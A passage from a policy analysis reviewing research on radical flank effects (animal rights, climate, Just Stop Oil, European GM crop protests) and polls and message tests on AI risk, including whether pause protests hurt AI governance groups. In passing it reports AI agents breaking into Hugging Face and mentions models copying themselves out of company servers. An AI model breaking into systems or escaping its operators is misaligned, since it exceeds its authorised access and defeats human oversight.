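Testimony from Washington and Westminster has no comparison group, but an experiment can include one. Researchers randomly assign people to read about either a radical group or a milder one, then ask them all what they think of the moderates in the same movement. People who read about the radicals should like the moderates less if guilt by association is stronger than contrast, and more if contrast is stronger. The second result would be a positive radical flank effect.

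The best experiments are about animal rights and the environment, and their participants are members of the public. These experiments can show whether the mechanism that Levin and Leicht describe operates in other movements and which kinds of radicalism trigger it, but they can't settle the argument about AI.

### Radical tactics and radical demands

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the effects of tactics and demands separately, which earlier researchers had not tried to do. In their first online experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. Depending on the version they read, the first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to the human use of animals. Its members either marched peacefully and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, threw blood and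 entrails over meat trucks, and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which held peaceful demonstrations against cruelty, and said how much they supported it.

The second experiment, on the climate, had 1,656 participants. The first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within a year. Its members either marched, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, organised petitions and demonstrated peacefully. The researchers had registered their predictions and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterward.

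Average support for the moderate group, in each version of the story, was as follows:

| First group's tactics | First group's demand | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Averaged over both demands, radical tactics raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first experiment and from 69.31 to 73.15 in the second. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A randomly chosen person who had read about radical tactics would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who hadn't about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

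Radical demands made no significant difference to support for the moderates in either experiment. The second row of the table is the closest to PauseAI, which marches lawfully for a global halt. Support for the moderates was slightly higher in that row than in the first, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the climate experiment, a rough calculation from the published averages gives an effect for a radical demand alone of between a loss of 2 points and a gain of 5.5 points out of 100. A large loss is therefore unlikely, at least among people like the participants.

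Readers disliked the radical demand but didn't hold it against the other organisation. In the animal rights experiment, asking for an end to all use of animals cut support for the radical group from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the loss that radical tactics caused. In the climate experiment, the radical demand was less provocative than the radical tactics. It raised the group's rating for a radical agenda from 40 to 66, while stone-throwing raised its rating for radical tactics from 26 to 72. A more shocking demand might have affected views of the other organisation too.

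Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. Lobbyists look less radical next to people who throw stones, so readers feel closer to the lobbyists and support them more. Readers' answers fit that explanation, but the researchers measured those feelings without varying them, so supporting the lobbyists could also have made readers feel closer to them.

The design also heightens the contrast between the two groups, as the researchers admit, because participants read about them in quick succession. A congressional aide might see a protest in March and not meet a think tank until June, when she might remember only that AI safety people seemed odd. The comparison was also always with another, milder group. No participants read about a moderate group on its own, so the experiments don't show how governance groups would have fared if PauseAI had never existed.

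### How well the result holds up

In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues report similar experiments, which they ran before they knew of Simpson's results. In the first, 485 people in Britain read an invented newspaper article about a campaign to restore green food at a university's events. The main group, PlanetVeg, held a peaceful demonstration and emailed staff and students. In one version a second group was also peaceful, while in another its members harassed people and injured a security guard. Average support for PlanetVeg was 3.36 out of 7 when the second group was peaceful and 4.12 when it was violent. The difference was half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect in the American experiments.

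Their other experiment, with 455 Americans and an anti-fracking campaign in Uintah County, gave a weaker result. Average support for the moderates was 3.56 when the other group was peaceful and 3.83 when it rioted and vandalised the mayor's house. This difference of 0.16 standard deviations could easily be due to chance in a sample of that size. Among participants who already sympathised with environmentalism, support for the moderates was about half a point higher when the other group rioted, but the test of whether sympathisers responded differently from everyone else was inconclusive.

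Dasch and colleagues suggest one possible reason for the discrepancy that matters for AI. The American article said that the two groups had split from a single movement over tactics, whereas the British article mentioned no shared history. Readers may give moderates less credit for differing from radicals who were recently their colleagues. The two experiments also differed in country, cause and type of violence, so this explanation is only a guess.

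The British participants also rated PlanetVeg as slightly more extreme when the other group was violent (2.32 against 2.08), even though PlanetVeg was described identically, but they still supported it more. PlanetVeg seems to have suffered a little guilt by association while gaining more than it lost. This doesn't fit the idea that moderates gain because they seem less radical.

The most serious evidence against a positive effect is in a preprint, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, which describes a preregistered experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Participants read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport, or damage to infrastructure, and the researchers compared them with a control group. There was no evidence that the extreme actions increased support for a more moderate climate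 group. The sample was larger than all the others combined, so this null result deserves a lot of weight, but it doesn't show that moderates lost support.

An Austrian preprint, *They're going too far*, may help explain why results differ. In this preregistered experiment, 1,407 non-activist adults read about a moderate climate group that either criticised or endorsed the actions of radicals. The presence of radicals increased support for the moderates only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals. Participants saw critical moderates as less radical and identified with them more.

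| Experiment | Participants | What made the flank radical | Support for moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 Americans | Blockades, blood, some calls for violence | Up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 Americans | Property damage, stone-throwing | Up 0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, both | 2,772 Americans | Demands alone | No significant change |
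| Dasch and colleagues, campus food | 485 people in Britain | Harassment, an injury | Up 0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, fracking | 455 Americans | Riot, vandalism | Up 0.16, not significant |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 French citizens | Occupation, blockade, damage | No gain found |
| *They’re going too far* | 1,407 Austrians | Radical climate actions | Up only if moderates distanced themselves |

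None of these experiments found that a radical flank reduced overall support for a separate moderate group. This counts against the claim that radical groups generally discredit moderate ones by association. But five of the seven rows concern violence, blockades or sabotage, which PauseAI doesn't allow.

### What extreme protest does to the cause

Moderates could keep their own reputation and still suffer if voters turned against the policies they propose. Extreme tactics clearly hurt the radicals themselves. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, in *The Activist's Dilemma*, call this a dilemma because the same tactics win publicity. Their six experiments covered causes including animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Willer teaches, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.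 Extreme protest here means protest that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others or both.

In one of the experiments, people read about an invented animal rights group, Free the Vulnerable, whose members either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by breaking into a testing facility. Average support was 3.07 for the marchers and 2.60 for the lawbreakers. It was about the same, 2.62, when the lawbreaking was more extreme.

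Two of these researchers, Feinberg and Willer, also worked on the 2022 experiments, and the results are compatible. The 2020 paper measured opinions of the radical group itself, while the 2022 experiments measured opinions of a moderate group in the same movement. The 2020 paper therefore does not support critics of activism who cite it as proof that radicals hurt moderates.

Findings conflict on whether extreme protest reduces support for the cause itself. The French experiment found that it reduced support for climate policies, including a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and that more extreme actions reduced support further. Simpson and colleagues tested for such a loss and found none. Nylund and colleagues also found none in a 2025 study, in which they asked 178 Australian students and 511 British adults about peaceful rallies and about blockades with spray paint. The blockades lowered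 people's opinions of the activists but not of the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025).

The French finding should worry governance groups most, since they need lawmakers to back their policies and would gain little from popularity without that support. It applies most directly to Stop AI, whose members have blocked OpenAI's entrance. A lawful march is at the mild end of the French study's scale.

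### The motorway blockade

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing onto the gantries above it. Social Change Lab, which researches protest, knew the dates beforehand and had the polling company YouGov survey 1,741 adults on the Friday before the blockade and 1,415 of them again afterward. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a long-established environmental charity, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the study in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). Brent Simpson had also led the 2022 experiments, so the survey isn't a fully independent check on them.

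A rise of 2.6 points looks too small to trust. If YouGov had questioned two separate samples of 1,415 people, the usual 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,415 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,415) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. The second sample could simply have happened to include more environmentalists.

Asking the same people twice removes that kind of luck. Someone who supported Friends of the Earth both times adds nothing to the difference, and neither does someone who never supported it. Only people who change their answer matter. If a share *b* of the sample starts supporting the charity and a share *c* stops, the change is *b* − *c*, and its margin of error is

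1.96 × √((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / 1,415).

A rise of 2.6 points would be statistically significant if fewer than about a quarter of respondents changed their answer. For example, if 10% started and 7.4% stopped, the margin of error would be about 2.2 points, and the rise would be significant. If 15% started and 12.4% stopped, the margin would be 2.7 points, and the same rise would fall just short of significance. These percentages of switchers are invented, and weighting the sample to match the population would usually widen the margins a little. Ozden and Ostarek (2023) made the data for *Just Stop Oil November 2022 Polling* public, so anyone can count the actual switchers.

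In their own test, the researchers combined questions about the charity's activists, goals and activities into a score from 1 to 7 and compared averages instead of percentages. The average rose from 4.35 to 4.41, with a p-value of 0.03. This means that a change at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time if support had not really changed. So support probably did rise slightly.

The rise in support for Friends of the Earth could also have come from the UN climate conference COP27, which began the day before the blockade and was in the news throughout. To separate the two effects, the researchers tested whether people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil had also warmed to Friends of the Earth, and found that they had. Each extra step on a four-point awareness scale went with a gain of 0.09 in support (p = 0.007) and 0.14 in identification with the charity's activists (p =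 0.004).

However, average awareness rose by only 0.21 of a step. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives a gain of about 0.02, roughly a third of the total rise of 0.06. Even if awareness of Just Stop Oil caused that gain, most of the increase in support for Friends of the Earth came from something else, quite possibly COP27.

The awareness measure has problems too. A commenter on the Social Change Lab's post suspected that respondents were claiming to know more than they did, and the researchers replied that around 60% had claimed to know of an organisation that doesn't exist. Subtracting each person's first answer from the second removes some of this exaggeration, but not if people exaggerate more the second time. Someone who read more climate news that fortnight might also have heard more about both organisations. The researchers answer that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support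 for the charity but not with support for climate policies, which general climate news should also have raised.

As in the experiments, the survey's setup made it easy to contrast a radical group with a moderate one, and few people get such a clear comparison from the news. The questionnaire, *Radical Flank Effect Survey Questions*, introduced Just Stop Oil as a group that organises protests such as blocking roads, then immediately introduced Friends of the Earth as a charity that uses petitions and legal challenges.

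People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were no more willing to donate to Friends of the Earth, sign its petition or attend its events. Greater awareness was associated with slightly lower support for climate policies, but the association wasn't statistically significant. There were also signs of polarisation, with sceptics of environmental groups becoming less supportive of climate policy and sympathisers more supportive, but this pattern wasn't significant in the before-and-after data. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect "to a very small extent", which seems fair.

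### Over a longer period

In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied several years of German news. They used a language model to rate 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments for their attitude to Fridays for Future, which held authorised demonstrations, and checked a sample of the results against human ratings. They then tested whether attitudes changed after coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads.

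In the month after heavy coverage of Last Generation, articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than expected from that group's own coverage, as did comments on left-leaning news sites. Comments on right-leaning sites became less favourable. Over longer periods the gains disappeared, and comments on left-leaning sites were somewhat less favourable than the baseline. If AI policy followed this pattern, a protest would briefly help governance groups with people already inclined to agree with them and hurt them with people who aren't. The brief gain would not be worth the loss, because these groups need votes from both parties in Congress.

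Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign shows how opponents can use a radical group for political attacks. Berglund and colleagues counted 1,353 British articles that used "eco-zealots" along with the group's name, most of them in the Daily Mail, and Rishi Sunak took up the phrase as prime minister. The government and right-leaning newspapers also tried to tie the group to the Labour Party. Leicht fears this use of radicals. Even so, the researchers found that the group hadn't turned the public or policymakers against net zero policies and had forced politicians to take a position on new oil and gas licences. They were less sure about its effect on support for climate activism and on laws against protest.

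### European protests against genetically modified crops

One of Clare's readers pointed out that campaigners opposed genetically modified (GM) crops by name. In Europe they largely won, against a wealthy industry that described its product as revolutionary. The case is useful because governments acted on the activists' radical demand.

Campaigners had been questioning GM crops since the 1980s without attracting much interest. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose quickly, from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and by the spring of 1999 campaigns against the major supermarkets had forced them to remove GM ingredients from their products. That June, five national governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a de facto moratorium that lasted into the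 next decade.

The protests were often small and sometimes absurd. Activists took over Monsanto's headquarters dressed as superheroes and protested naked at the World Food Summit. Monsanto, the leading seed company, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998 and still lost. The EU also tightened its labelling laws in the same period, which is evidence against the view that silly protests and a demand for a ban necessarily make moderate regulation impossible.

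But it can't show that the protests caused the result, because we don't know what European labelling law would have looked like without them. In 1996, mad cow disease became a scandal and the first shipments of GM crops arrived. Early in 1997, scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. These events would have made people nervous about food and biology even without activists. The campaigners also had the support of farmers, consumer groups, churches, and Green politicians in several national governments.

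GM crops differ greatly from AI. A single European government could ban a crop within its borders and help block approvals for the whole EU, while a pause on AI needs the United States and probably China to take part. Shoppers gained little from GM food beyond slightly lower prices, whereas many people use chatbots every day. Governments also didn't think they were in an arms race over GM crops. GM protests are therefore better evidence about whether moderate rules can survive alongside a radical campaign than about whether a pause on AI can succeed.

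### How much carries over to AI

Most pause protests combine mild tactics with a radical demand. Among the researchers cited here, only Simpson and colleagues tested that combination separately, and they found no significant change in support for moderates. On this evidence, PauseAI's marches should not discredit governance groups or do much to make them look reasonable. When activists cite the radical flank effect to defend a peaceful march, they are relying on results from groups that threw stones.

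What counts as radical also depends on the place. A climate activist from Singapore, commenting on the Social Change Lab's findings, said that standing alone in the street for 15 minutes would count as radical there, because the police must approve even a solo protest. An official who associates AI safety with research papers might likewise see an ordinary march as extreme. A hunger strike, which none of the experiments included, is even harder to classify because the striker breaks no law and harms only himself.

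The studies also did not vary how frightening a group's predictions were. A group can ask for an end to fossil fuels within a year without claiming that everybody will die. These studies therefore can't show whether lawmakers turn away from AI safety because they find talk of extinction absurd.

The participants were members of the public, and most answered questions minutes after reading a short description. Officials meet organisations repeatedly, know who pays for them and have to defend their choices to colleagues. An experienced aide may be better than the public at telling a think tank from a protest group, and if so, guilt by association should be weaker. Or she may know the difference and still avoid both because a hostile newspaper could connect them. Public support matters to her mainly because it affects votes, and a change of 0.14 standard deviations in warmth towards a think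 tank probably wouldn't affect them.

A few studies look at decisions with more at stake, such as donations and votes. Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, found that radical Black organisations in the 1960s brought moderate civil rights groups more money from white donors. By contrast, research that Dasch and colleagues review links violent protests to more white votes for the Republicans, and environmental sabotage to fewer Green Party votes nearby. These donors and voters were responding to much more serious events than a permitted march outside Google DeepMind.

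Familiarity may also matter. Just over half of the British public already supported Friends of the Earth before the motorway blockade, so many people had a settled opinion of the group before the protest annoyed them. Hardly anyone outside the field has heard of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which according to Leicht makes it more vulnerable to guilt by association. But the experiments used invented groups that no participant had heard of, and those groups didn't lose support.

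Researchers in the experiments told participants that there were two organisations with different names and habits, a distinction that is harder to get across in AI policy. Simpson and colleagues warn that if opponents convince the public that the wings are really one group, the benefit to moderates could vanish or turn into a loss. They did not test this, but suggest it as something to study. AI safety's critics have already tried to convince the public of this by mapping shared funding and using the label "doomer" for both wings. Leicht also claims that AI has no matching moderate wing in Congress. If that is true, there is nobody who could benefit from the contrast.

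### Should governance groups criticise activists?

In the Austrian experiment, moderates who distanced themselves from the radicals did better than those who endorsed them. This seems to favor distancing, but the comparison leaves out saying nothing, which is what most governance groups do. The moderate groups in Simpson's experiments never mentioned the radicals and still gained. The Austrian experiment shows most clearly that a think tank shouldn't endorse actions the public dislikes.

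What the moderates criticise also matters. The Austrian moderates objected to the radicals' actions. A governance group can easily do the same if someone threatens AI company staff or blocks a door, and since PauseAI has also condemned violence, this would separate both groups from the offender. When PauseAI holds a lawful march, the governance group can criticise only the demand or the warning behind it. Radical demands did moderates no measurable harm in the American experiments, so the group would have less to gain from attacking PauseAI's demand.

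Criticising pause activists could also hurt a moderate group's own cause. If a think tank tells a senator that calls for a pause are hysterical, and then asks her to require audits because AI could cause a catastrophe, she may reasonably conclude that the catastrophe isn't very likely and that the audits can wait. The think tank would improve its own image but weaken the case for its bill. The Austrian researchers measured support for the moderate group, which could rise even in this case. Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, from the University of Hamburg, suggests that radical and moderate groups can both benefit when they emphasise the same grievances, with the radicals bringing attention and the moderates using it.

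Criticizing activists won't remove every kind of association with them. If an official distrusts a think tank because it shares a donor with activists, a disapproving statement doesn't change who funds the think tank. Staff who privately want a pause would also be committing the dishonesty that Leahy and Alfour complained about if they condemned one in public.

A group can get much of this separation without openly criticizing pause activists. It can explain why it is asking for audits and not a moratorium, and agree that the danger is serious if it believes that. Nobody has yet tested whether this works as well as open criticism, but the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could describe the same AI think tank and the same pause march to every participant, and vary whether the think tank condemns the marchers, disagrees politely, endorses them or ignores them. By asking about the audit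 bill as well as the think tank, they could also see whether criticizing the marchers raises support for the think tank but lowers support for the bill. Congressional staff's answers would matter most, but they would be harder to recruit.

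## Polls and message tests on AI risk

Polls and message tests cover AI and the claim that everyone might die, which the experiments on other movements did not. Like those experiments, they question the public and not officials. If extinction rhetoric or the demand for a pause put people off AI safety policy, support for it should be low, or should drop among people who have just heard the message.

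### How the answer moves with the question

In October 2026, a poll by The Associated Press and the research centre NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

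Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a spring 2025 Gallup survey in which 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Gallup's partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that wants American technology to stay ahead of China's, so critics can't easily dismiss the result as a pause campaigner's poll. According to Longterm Wiki's *Failed and Stalled AI Policy Proposals*, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Mentioning slower development therefore seems to have reduced support by about 17 points.

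Support for a pause depends much more on how the question is worded. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, reported that just under two-thirds of survey respondents supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). A year later, a YouGov poll for CBS found that very few Americans wanted to stop AI completely. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, yet they also wanted to slow down (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports the result of a starker choice, between slow, careful development and fast, careless development.

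| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults, nationally representative | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI fast even if that means fewer rules | 80% to 9% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans | Creating AI slowly and getting it right, even if that delays breakthroughs, or quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
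| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | An immediate pause until AI is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 US adults | Slowing AI down or stopping it completely | Very few for stopping |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

PauseAI's demand is close to the Future of Life Institute's question because it would let development resume once someone could guarantee a system's safety. An opponent could describe the same demand as stopping AI while China carries on, which is much closer to the option that hardly anyone chose in the CBS poll. Activists who cite the institute's two-thirds figure should add that the question, as the institute summarises it, mentions no cost, and opponents who cite CBS should add that its poll didn't offer a pause with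 a condition for ending it.

The Axios figures add up to 100% because the question offered no middle option. In Gallup's survey, 11% picked neither side. Because few people will say they prefer mistakes, a forced choice pushes undecided people towards the option that sounds more responsible.

Polls find a general wish for caution whoever pays for them, even though sponsors choose the questions. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but bipartisan majorities still favoured five AI proposals then before Congress. This is better evidence of settled support than answers to a question that includes no opposing argument. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious path, reached a similar conclusion in June 2024. Its director, Daniel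 Colson, said in TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* that voters did not see stopping AI as an option but wanted "some third way" between that and giving the industry free rein.

A pause is probably less popular than safety rules, at least when the question makes the pause sound permanent. That doesn't show that campaigning for a pause makes safety rules less popular. To test this, a pollster could ask half the sample about a safety rule, such as audits, and ask the other half the same question after describing a campaign for a pause. No such test on AI appears to have been published.

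Polls over time also show no sign of a large backlash. In 2023, 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. AP-NORC's 64% came from a different question, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show a decline. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that the share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Activists grew louder over this period, but AI also improved and spread, and worry might have risen further without the activists.

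A backlash could instead be partisan, with conservatives rejecting safety rules they associate with the left. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. But Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) started from the premise that AI had not yet become strongly polarising in advanced democracies, and surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why.

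### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Critics such as Representative Foushee said that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a catastrophic threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

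The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce worry about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the first experiment they raised the rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the third the rise was 0.12 points, which was no longer significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested.

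One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, with a corrected p-value of 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. But the third experiment, with 4,800 people, found a change of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. A few stray results like this are to be expected with 69 preregistered hypotheses.

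The experiments measured how people rate risks, and a reader can rate a risk higher while thinking less of whoever warned about it. Hoes and Gilardi also asked whether people supported AI policies and would sign a petition for responsible AI development. Those answers are more direct evidence of whether extinction rhetoric puts people off safety policy, but the article's main text doesn't report them. The data are public, so another researcher could analyze them.

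The experiments also don't resolve Foushee's objection, because a committee can hold only a limited number of hearings even if voters can worry about extinction and facial recognition at the same time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about the study, treating it as evidence against distraction in individuals but not against distraction in funding or regulatory attention.

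### Which messages make people act

Existential risk ranked last of six themes in a survey of which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey, which had 1,063 respondents and ran in October 2025. It tested three messages on each theme: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, and children also did well. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked fourth.

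This ranking is good evidence about which of the 18 messages to choose for a leaflet, but it can't show whether any of them repels people, though campaigners often cite it as evidence that talk of extinction does. A message gains a point each time someone picks it as best and loses one each time someone picks it as worst. Each question produces one pick of each kind, so the scores add up to zero, and some messages have to finish below zero even if all 18 make people keener to act. The ranking would look the same if all 18 put people off to varying degrees.

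Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and respond poorly to dangers outside their own experience. Their test didn't measure any of these causes. It also used only three messages per theme, and a single line about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health. The other two messages on that theme averaged zero. Most of the team worked at organisations that promote public engagement with AI risk, and the paper argues for the approach that did best in the test.

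*How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding request on Manifund from Social Change Lab, which ran the motorway survey, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who do anything about it. In March 2026, the lab ran a preregistered trial in which 3,467 British adults read about AI harms, and measured their willingness to act. On an index that set environmental harms at 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial also measured some actual behaviour.

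Environmental harm wasn't among the American themes, which may be why jobs ranked first there. Abel Brodeur and his co-authors also found in a 2025 experiment that criticism of AI's energy use raised support for regulating it. Like the American ranking, though, the British index is relative. A low score means that extinction moved people less than water and electricity did. It doesn't establish a backlash, which would require readers to become less willing to act than people who had read nothing.

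The little evidence on that comparison points the other way. Wilson, who favours more public outreach, had 100 people read a short explanation of superintelligence, and 56% became more supportive of federal regulation. The pilot was small, and people who have just read an argument may say what they think its author wants to hear. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a larger experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot and the design of chemical weapons all raised concern about AI. None of the stories was about human extinction, though chemical weapons are also an alarming subject.

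A more likely reason for extinction's weak showing is that people consider it bad but improbable. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment thought catastrophe would matter about as much as immediate harms but was much less likely. When Rethink Priorities' *British public perception of existential risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction, 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. In the five US and Chinese studies in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, participants wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought the chance would have to be higher before prevention became the top priority.

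These beliefs may have changed since. Most Americans in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. By the time of the poll, they had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### No test of protests or the doomer label

None of this research varied whether an activist or an expert delivered the message. In the closest test, Brodeur's, it made almost no difference whether a scientist or a journalist was speaking about AI and energy. Both are respectable professions, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to a hunger striker.

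No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to reading about an AI protest, or whether they judge the same proposal differently when it is called a "doomer" bill rather than a safety bill. Both experiments would be easy to run. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a suitable method, comparing British adults who read real news articles about climate protests with others who read none. Until someone does this for AI, the claim that pause protests turn the public against safety rules rests on analogy. In the closest analogous case, where activists made a radical demand but used peaceful tactics, there was no significant loss of support for moderates.

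### Whether to lead with extinction

Some people who fear extinction from AI now think campaigns should start with other issues. Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out the case. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He regards these issues as symptoms of the same problem that worries the AI safety field, which is that nobody can hold a few investors and executives to account. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit on extinction risk, says advocates must take "side roads to get to the destination".

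Sherman's case also shows that a speaker who starts with a milder subject, such as jobs, can still say something opponents can use. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead public engagement and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want AI shut down.

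Leicht thinks a broad movement would end up dropping the issue of extinction. He adds that arguments about loss of control are not the main reason people support AI regulation now. A contributor to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* raises a related worry, that political will gathered under a broad "stop AI" banner can end up serving someone else's interests. The contributor cites the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to restrain American railroads but which the railroads may have used to suppress competition.

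A reader of Transformer denied that the everyday worries and the catastrophic one are the same problem. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its overseers, which can happen without anyone losing a job. This objection matters when legislators write the details. A lawmaker who supports audits to protect workers has no particular reason to require auditors to check whether a model can copy itself out of a company's servers. If she later learns that the campaign wanted the audits mainly for that check, she may feel misled. This is the kind of dishonesty Leahy and Alfour complained of.

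But a campaign can lead with something else and still mention extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a message that begins with jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ends with future catastrophe. The firm tested messages in July and August 2026 on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, and says that this order worked with all of them. Focus groups are small and this was not a randomised experiment, so the script is promising but its effect has not been measured. Using this order does answer the charge of concealment, because the campaign states its main reason to everyone who listens to the end.

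The break-in also weakens one argument for avoiding the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people had no experience they could connect to an AI system escaping control, but a year later the break-in gave them a news story. Also, the best opening for voters isn't necessarily the best one for officials. ControlAI starts its briefings with the extinction statement and has persuaded many lawmakers to sign something.

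### Strong support, low priority

A summer 2025 survey that Trippenbach and colleagues draw on asked roughly 2,000 people in each of five countries what problems mattered to them. AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Politicians lose little by ignoring a view that most voters hold if few of them base their vote on it.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters who divide as in Gallup's survey, so that 80,000 want safety rules even at the cost of speed and 9,000 prefer speed. If one in 200 of the first group would change their vote over the issue, that is 400 votes. If one in 20 of the second group would, perhaps because they work in the industry, that is 450. The smaller side has more electoral weight despite being outnumbered almost nine to one, even before it spends any money on advertising. (The shares who would switch are invented.)

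The best argument for activism in the polls is that most voters already agree with the activists about the speed of AI development but don't treat it as urgent, which activism could change. The figures on priority are also getting old. By October 2026 data centres had become prominent in major midterm races, though a voter who is angry about a data centre may not care about model audits. AP-NORC's eight-in-ten figure doesn't settle how much priority voters give AI either, because respondents could call any number of goals important without ranking AI against the cost of living.

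Even if the public sees AI risk as urgent, officials might not change their view of the people who advise them. In 2023 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark took the polling as a sign that elite and popular opinion had diverged. *Technology companies need to do more to build their social licence*, from the British technology trade body techUK, finds a sharp contrast between a negative public and confident leaders in politics, business and the media. President Trump continued to oppose a slowdown while 67% of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI.

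Pollsters ask whether people want AI rules, not whether they believe a particular think tank. A legislative aide could accept that most voters want AI kept under control and still think the governance groups are alarmist, or suspect that the groups' donors paid to stir up the concern. She might even see the poll as a reason to write a safety bill without those groups.

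## What followed radical interventions in Washington and the US states

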